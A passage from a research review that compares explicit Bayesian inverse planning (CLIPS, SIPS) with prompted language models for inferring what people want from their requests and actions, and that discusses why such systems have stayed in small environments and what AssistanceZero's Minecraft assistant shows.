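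Inferring the intention first helped both kinds of model with ambiguous requests. The trained network has about five million parameters, a tiny fraction of GPT-4 Turbo's size, yet it beat people at the two hardest levels. It had probably learned which goals the benchmark's generator tends to produce, which the people couldn't know. Its strong results on HandMeThat are therefore weak evidence of how well it would do in real kitchens.

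GPT-4 Turbo's low scores also have several causes. Of its level 2 failures, 36% were planning errors such as invalid actions, 31% came from inferring the wrong intention, and 23% were redundant actions, such as handing over something already in its place. Many of these failures would therefore have remained even if the model had always understood what the person wanted.

FISER can be compared with explicit goal inference on an older version of the benchmark. At level 2, FISER succeeded 63% of the time, while a system by Cao and colleagues that searched repeatedly through a hand-built symbolic goal space succeeded 25% of the time.

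*CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-5, two smaller versions of it and a small open model, on 400 HandMeThat episodes. One set of prompts followed FISER's two steps. The other added a generated story and picture for every action the person had taken. The two sets of prompts did not differ significantly in performance for any model at any level. The pictures were generated from the text, so they contained no new information about what the person wanted. Performance depended on how capable the model was and how ambiguous the request was. This suggests that better models infer intentions better without any new method, but neither approach includes a Bayesian engine, so the study can't show whether one would still help. The paper also describes Tomcat, which shows a language model a few worked examples of step-by-step reasoning about unclear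 instructions. Tomcat matched human participants on a task that its makers designed.

Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, tested direct prompting in Doors, Keys and Gems. They gave GPT-4 the grid, as a matrix and in words, with 14 worked examples. One version of the prompt also included norms based on the philosopher H. P. Grice's view that cooperative speakers should be sufficiently informative, truthful, relevant and clear. With these norms, the model had to identify which one an instruction broke, then work out what the speaker probably meant or ask her.

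For example, a player says "Can you pass me the red keys?" on a map with three red keys, where one gem is behind two red doors. With the norms, GPT-4 identified that the request didn't specify a number, inferred that she needed two keys and fetched the two nearest. Without the norms, it fetched one. Over 55 instructions on 25 of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' grids, task accuracy was 95.3% with the norms and 74.7% without. The norms also led the model to overinterpret three of the 20 clear instructions, which it classed as incomplete.

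The 95.3% isn't comparable with CLIPS's precision of 0.97. In 30 of the 55 cases the instruction was invalid, irrelevant or ambiguous, and the right response was to ask a question, which CLIPS can't do. The prompt contained the map and the instruction but no record of the principal's moves. If the principal asks for a red door and there are two, this assistant asks which one she means, even if her route has made the answer obvious. Saad and colleagues had the assistant describe its actions in words because GPT-4 was poor at finding routes. The first author scored the answers. They didn't compare the assistant with CLIPS or any other explicit method.

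### How much of the advantage remains

The gap between explicit inference and direct prompting has narrowed since 2023 on the simplest puzzles. GPT-4V's judgements in the two-player puzzle barely correlated with people's, but by 2025 o3's correlated at 0.81. The two studies used different puzzles and human judgements, but the change is much too large to be explained by those differences. On questions about hidden beliefs, explicit inference still did clearly better than the reasoning models of early 2025. In the puzzles with unusual rules, it did noticeably better than o3 only when keys were reusable.

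For ambiguous commands, the record is thinner:

| Test | Does the person make a request? | Does the assistant see her actions? | Strongest language model tested | Compared with explicit Bayesian inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS puzzles | Yes | Yes | GPT-4V (2023) | Yes |
| SIFToM kitchen tasks | Yes | Yes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes |
| HandMeThat | Yes | Yes | GPT-5 | No |
| Saad and colleagues' puzzles | Yes | No | GPT-4 | No |
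| MMToM-QA | No | Yes | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes |
| LIRAS's tests | No | Yes | o3 | Yes |
| Gusmão and colleagues' planning problems | No | Yes | GPT-5.4 | No, landmark counting |

SIFToM is the most recent evidence for explicit inference on words and actions together, since adding it to Gemini 2.5 Flash made the smaller model outperform Gemini 2.5 Pro. This advantage has not been tested against the frontier models of 2026. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues used GPT-5 on requests but without a Bayesian engine, and Gusmão and colleagues used GPT-5.4 but did not study requests.

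The missing experiment would be easy to run, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have released their puzzles and code. Someone could give a current reasoning model the 30 grid problems as PDDL, along with the principal's moves and words, and set no limit on its reasoning. If the model matched CLIPS, the remaining arguments for an explicit engine would be its speed, its reliable probabilities or the ease of checking its reasoning. The test would also need new maps, because the originals have been public since 2024 and may be in the model's training data.

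## Why explicit inverse planning has stayed in small environments

Even if CLIPS outperformed a current reasoning model on those 30 grid problems, it would have done so on maps with only four possible goals. The other systems that combine words and actions and calculate at least part of the inference explicitly are also small:

| System | Environment | Possible goals | What the players can do |
|---|---|---|---|
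| Earlier model by Ying and colleagues | Doors, Keys and Gems | 4 | Move, wait, pick up or hand over a key, unlock a door |
| CLIPS | Doors, Keys and Gems | 4 | The same |
| CLIPS | VirtualHome | 6 or 12 | Move, pick up and put down household items |
| Robot that builds with a partner | Four-by-four-by-four building grid | 4 | Place or remove a piece, send a message |
| BALI | Simulated kitchen | 30 recipes, which the robot didn't know in the main test | Nine kinds of cooking step |

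SIFToM's robot chose among six breakfasts, and the Baxter robot chose among four or six objects on a table. The largest set of possible goals was the 70 ingredients in Whitney and colleagues' simulated kitchen, where each goal was a single object and the robot didn't need to plan.

Some of these environments are apartments and kitchens, not just grids, but in each case the researchers wrote out the objects and actions by hand, and usually the goals too. Systems that use a person's actions but not her words have scaled much further. One has helped people build houses in Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs for the house.

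### Too many goals and commands to list

CLIPS goes through every combination of goal and plan, and the number of goals can grow much faster than the environment. Its table-setting scene has only twelve goals. If the principal could want zero to four each of plates, forks, knives and bowls, there would be 624 goals, excluding the empty table. Adding four more kinds of item would raise this to 390,624.

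Commands multiply too. In the grid, a command can mention up to three of the salient actions in a plan. If the plan has m of them, the number of possible commands is at most

C(m, 1) + C(m, 2) + C(m, 3)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k actions from m. Ten salient actions allow 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 commands, and thirty allow 4,525. Under VirtualHome's limit of four actions per command, the totals are 385 and 31,930. The language model has to score the principal's sentence against each one.

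The actual numbers are smaller because CLIPS merges commands that become identical once it removes the names of particular objects, and in the grid it discards any command with more than two types of action. It also sends all the commands to the language model in one batch, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

For future work, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest instead having a language model translate the sentence into a few likely commands, with its output constrained to the grammar of valid commands. The program would then correct for how often the model proposes each command, as the particle filter in Block Words does for proposed words. "Pass me the red key" might require a handful of scores instead of thousands.

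### Planning for every goal

CLIPS also has to compute what a sensible principal would do next for each goal. In the grid, it updates all sixteen plans at every step. For each plan, it searches from every state that is one move away, and each search can examine up to 262,144 (2¹⁸) states. With five neighbouring states, the limit across all sixteen plans is about 21 million states per step. Most searches end much sooner, because the planner reuses routes it has already found and ignores keys that don't help reach the gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that planning was close to real time at most steps.

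There is a theoretical reason to expect trouble in larger environments. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for a simple planning notation of the kind PDDL extends. The problem is therefore at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method solves every case quickly. However, the result concerns the hardest cases, which do not include tasks like laying a table, and an observer only needs to consider plans that a person might plausibly make.

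Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used this in 2020 in Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), the inference method for their model of a player who looks only a limited distance ahead. Earlier Bayesian methods worked out the best action for every goal in advance, ideally in every state. SIPS is a particle filter that keeps ten guesses per goal, each with a partial plan, and extends a plan only when the player has gone beyond it. The searches are short because the modeled player stops searching after about 38 states on average. Like the later filter for Block Words, SIPS drops poor guesses. It can also try goals close to the player's current state, or replan from around the point where a guess stopped matching the player's actions.

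The table compares SIPS with an older method that calculates a Boltzmann policy for each goal in advance. Accuracy is the share of problems in which the true goal ranked first at the three-quarter point.

| Environment | Goals | Older method, seconds per step | SIPS, seconds per step | Older method, accuracy | SIPS, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.16 | 2.55 | 92% | 67% |
| Doors, Keys and Gems | 3 | 154 | 0.86 | 33% | 74% |
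| Block Words | 5 | 63.6 | 4.15 | 56% | 91% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 1,069 | 28.0 | 5% | 87% |

The older method outperformed SIPS only in the taxi problem, which has 125 states. In the key puzzle and the server attacks it did no better than guessing, because it hadn't converged after 250,000 updates. SIPS worked on the server problem, which has about 10³⁰ states, but it needed more than six minutes to start and 28 seconds per step on average. That was too slow, in 2020, to help someone while they worked.

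Zhi-Xuan's 2025 thesis reports that SIPS now runs faster than real time and scales to hundreds of possible goals, and the same researcher's *2024 faculty research statement* (2024) makes a similar claim. The published result that best matches these claims comes from the later version of Block Words, which has hundreds of possible words. A filter with 50 guesses took less than a second per action. The 2020 system, also with 50 guesses, took 4.15 seconds in Block Words with only five words. The hardware and the puzzles may have differed, but this is good evidence that planning time need not rise in proportion to the number of goals.

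The player in Block Words never speaks. The tests of CLIPS, which did include speech, used between four and twelve goals and listed them all, because this was feasible and avoided random variation from sampling. A particle version of CLIPS with hundreds of goals would be a natural next step, but these tests don't show how well it would work.

### Describing the environment

An explicit planner can only reason about objects and actions that someone has described to it. For each of its two environments, CLIPS needed PDDL rules, action costs, a list of salient actions and a set of example commands with matching sentences. VirtualHome also needed its own formula for estimating costs and a change to the model of speech. The researchers removed every command that involved an action by the principal, because none of their VirtualHome instructions mentioned one. This was a reasonable way to save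 computation, but the model does not cover requests such as "I'll get the wine, can you get the glasses?"

According to Hosseynzadeh and colleagues, the older Bayesian approaches share this dependence on hand-written goals and rules, which makes them hard to apply to open-ended instructions. Language models can now do some of the writing. LIRAS, for example, generated PDDL rules from a puzzle's instructions. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), researchers fix the structure of the probabilistic model and a language model fills in the parts that depend on the situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that salience could also be learned, either from recorded speech or by working out which actions are distinctive of a particular goal.

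Perception is hard to automate because something has to turn a video into a list of objects and actions before a planner can use it, and mistakes accumulate. If a vision model identifies each grid cell correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every cell of a ten-by-ten map right only 37% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy per cell, the figure rises to 90%. Errors in empty corners do no harm, but missing a door can change which goal is inferred to be most likely.

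LIRAS worked around this by reading images one cell at a time, but Ying and colleagues still specified the grid size and available actions in the instructions. AutoToM accepts only text, so they used vision models to describe the same images, but the descriptions were often incomplete or inaccurate. BALI avoided the problem in its physical trials by having people say their actions aloud. Both workarounds would be hard to use in a real kitchen, which has no grid and where few cooks would narrate every step.

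Better vision models would reduce this obstacle and help any assistant. A language model that answers directly also has to perceive the scene correctly, but it doesn't need the scene in a fixed symbolic form, so it can take account of an object that the rules leave out.

### People who don't behave like the model

The Boltzmann formula treats every odd action as a separate, random mistake. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which presents a system that infers goals from written scene descriptions, acknowledges that the formula covers unsystematic mistakes but not other departures from perfect rationality.

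This can cause large errors when the principal is idle. Suppose she stops for four turns to answer her phone. If she wants the yellow gem, she needs a key from the assistant, so the model gives each turn of waiting a probability of 0.4. If she wants the green gem, she could walk to it, so each wait has a probability of 0.1. Four waits then favour yellow by 256 to 1, although they have nothing to do with her goal. Adding a 5% chance that she is distracted for the whole period, regardless of her goal, reduces the ratio to about 1.5 to 1.

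This repair is simple because its cause is known. Habits would need different repairs. If a person always collects keys from left to right, a model that assumes she takes the shortest route will treat her detours as carelessness, and an assistant that responds by lowering β will learn less from everything else she does. People may also avoid asking a stranger or a boss for help, even when asking would save time. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* represents this behaviour with costs that depend on the relationship between two people, alongside the value of the goal and the physical effort.

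In a small pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the goals of players, some of whom made mistakes. The eight people's judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with those of SIPS and 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann method. When the player who wanted the blue gem turned back for a second key, people switched their guess to blue, but the Boltzmann method still gave the yellow gem a high probability, because under that method undoing a step is a fairly likely accident. SIPS also inferred the goals of five real players reasonably well. Three-quarters of the way through, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the key puzzle and 73% in Block Words.

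Better models of speakers need recordings of people who talk and act while pursuing a known goal, but studies of explicit joint models have few. Ying and colleagues' study and CLIPS used instructions written by the researchers, and SIFToM's second test had only 36 videos. HandMeThat has many more episodes, but a program generated them. Such data are enough to test whether a system works as intended, but they show little about how often real people ask for help, what they leave out, or whether their words and movements are independent given the plan, as the joint model assumes.

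### Probabilities that are hard to obtain

CLIPS needs the probability of a sentence the principal has already spoken. Chat interfaces usually return text, and any probabilities they supply typically cover only the words the model has just generated. A designer can't use such an interface to score "Pass me the red key" under each command, however good the model is. OpenAI has withdrawn curie, which could do this, and the scheduled shutdown date for davinci-002 has also passed.

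Open-weight models solve the problem of access, because anyone with the hardware to run one can download it and calculate the probability it assigns to any text. Those probabilities may still be poorly calibrated, since many of the best open models have also had the further training that tends to make probabilities overconfident.

A literal listener used as a baseline for CLIPS had the opposite problem. It had to choose among a larger set of commands, and it worked better with text-davinci-002, a tuned model that concentrated its probability on the sensible ones. When OpenAI also withdrew that model, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imitated it by running the base model davinci-002 at a temperature of 0.5. A temperature T raises the probability of each possible next piece of text to the power 1/T and rescales the results, which sharpens the probabilities when T is below 1 and flattens them when T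 is above 1. At T = 2, an overconfident ratio of 10,000 to 1 between two commands would shrink to roughly 100 to 1. This could make a tuned model usable, although the right temperature would have to be estimated from data.

Other designers have replaced the probability with a rating, so the building robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* needs neither a separate optimal plan for every goal nor access to the model's internal probabilities. But ratings can miss weak evidence. Gusmão and colleagues reproduce an answer in which a model gave all the candidate goals the same likelihood after someone put down one block, because the action didn't single out any of them. A planner would normally give the goals at least slightly different likelihoods, since the same move can be a step towards one tower and a detour on the way to another.

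Replacing the planner with a language model doesn't make a system fast either. BALI took 12 to 14 seconds per step on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, even though it looked only two steps ahead, used a small model and ran its calls in parallel. If it had to compute on half of the 22.7 steps in an average recipe, the cook would wait about two and a half minutes in total. Whitney and colleagues' filter, which multiplied simple formulas, updated 14 times a second. Ghose and colleagues suggest that BALI could discard more actions early, store ratings for reuse and run smaller models. These changes should shorten the delay considerably, so BALI's current speed is poor evidence of a lasting obstacle.

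### Minecraft without a list of goals

The best evidence that goal inference can work at a much larger scale comes from *AssistanceZero* (2025), in which Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in a simplified version of Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the finished house. The world measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position holds one of nine materials or air. There are more than 20,000 possible moves and block placements, though few are valid at any moment. According to the researchers, earlier assistance games had around ten or fewer possible goals.

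The assistant uses a neural network that takes the history of the game and outputs, for every position, the probability of each type of block. With 1,100 positions and 10 types of block, that is 11,000 numbers, whereas storing a probability for every possible house would take 10⁴⁰⁰. The network is recurrent, so it carries information forward from earlier steps and can revise all of these probabilities after each action. It also predicts the person's next action. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, uses both predictions to choose the assistant's next action.

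The probability p that an individual block is correct is enough to decide whether to place it. A correct placement reduces the remaining work by one action and earns 1 point, while a wrong one loses 1. Placing the block earns 2p − 1 points on average, so it is worth doing only when p is above 50%. Early in training, almost every placement is wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues think this is why PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, learned to build almost nothing.

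This is still Bayesian inference in a sense. The network learns by predicting the true blocks in thousands of simulated games, and its predictions score best in training when they equal the posterior probabilities. The training houses act as the prior, and the simulated builder's behaviour supplies the likelihood. The heavy computation happens during training rather than while the person waits. In one test, the assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the search and used the network alone.

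With a simulated builder, the assistant placed about a quarter of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. In a study with real people, it significantly reduced the number of blocks they had to place or break. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitating an expert human assistant. When a person broke one block of a wall that the assistant had built too high, the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

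The experiment also tested several models of the builder, including one based on PPO that approximates Boltzmann rationality:

| Model of the builder | Average surprise at real people's actions | Share of the house finished in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 96% |
| Imitation of recordings | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | – | 42% |

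Surprise is measured as cross entropy, which is lower when a model gives real actions a higher probability. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, guessing evenly among 20,000 actions would score 9.9, so the Boltzmann-style model did worse than that. A lower β might have lowered its cross entropy by making it less confident, but the result is still a reason for caution about relying on the formula in a rich environment. The model that combined imitation with planning behaved most like people overall, and the researchers built it from only 18 recorded games played by five people.

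The players in Laidlaw and colleagues' environment can't use language. They can only move, place or break a block, or do nothing, so a person who wants a stone roof has to show it by starting to build one. The researchers describe the assistant as understanding pragmatic communication and learning from corrections, but all of that communication happens through actions. They propose a chat version in which messages would count as actions, written task descriptions would be the hidden goals, and a language model would play the human. AssistanceZero removes the fixed list of goals and the hand-written planner, but only for a person who says nothing. It would also need new training for each new environment.

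### A limit, a cost or a lack of demand

Exact inference can't handle 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, because no program could go through them one at a time. But an assistant doesn't need exact probabilities to be useful, so this limit alone doesn't explain why the environments have stayed small. SIPS reduces computation by generating short plans, and AssistanceZero does so by treating the house block by block. Neither result includes speech, but speech should usually make the search easier. For example, "I want a stone roof" rules out most houses at once, if the assistant can connect the words to the blocks.

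The evidence fits better with engineering effort as the explanation. Every environment for CLIPS needed new rules, costs and examples, and much of the software was specialised. Zhi-Xuan had to write the PDDL interpreter and the library that connects GPT-3 to probabilistic programs. In the *2025 startup grant proposal* (2025), Zhi-Xuan blames the slow progress of model-based approaches on intractable computation and a lack of accessible engineering frameworks, and argues that both can be overcome. Grant applicants have an incentive to present obstacles as surmountable, but the decreasing computation needed for planning in Block Words and the rules written by LIRAS support Zhi-Xuan's view.

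Lack of demand may explain why explicit inverse planning has stayed in small environments recently, but it can't explain the early years. SIPS had at most 20 goals in 2020, before language models were a viable alternative, and CLIPS had at most 12 when GPT-4V was doing barely better than chance on the grid. Once a general model gives acceptable answers without any setup, few companies or laboratories will pay someone to describe a kitchen in PDDL. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues note that recent work increasingly relies on language models instead of hand-specified goals. That could be because demand fell or because hand-written descriptions always took too much work, so the shift doesn't show which explanation is right.

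An experiment could separate the three explanations. Researchers could take the table-setting scene, keep both the words and the actions, and increase the number of goals from 12 to 624 and then to 390,624. At each size, they would run a particle version of CLIPS once with a hand-written description and once with one written by a language model, and record accuracy, delay and hours of human work. For comparison, a strong language model would answer the same problems directly.

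If CLIPS failed on the larger scenes even with a perfect description and plenty of computing time, that would point to a limit of the method. If it succeeded with the hand-written description but failed with the automatic one, the main obstacle would be the difficulty of describing the world. If both versions worked but the language model did equally well at every size, speed and reliable probabilities would be the main reasons left to build the explicit system. The results could also differ between environments. GPT-5.4's errors on Gusmão and colleagues' planning problems suggest that a better method would help on some tasks.

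The proposed chat version of AssistanceZero would be a more ambitious test because it would combine speech with a very large set of goals. The results would be hard to interpret if a language model played the human in both training and testing. An assistant could learn the habits of that simulated speaker and still misunderstand real people, whose requests are often shorter and depend more on what they are doing. The 18 Minecraft recordings were enough to build a useful model of silent builders, but nobody knows how many would be needed to model builders who talk.
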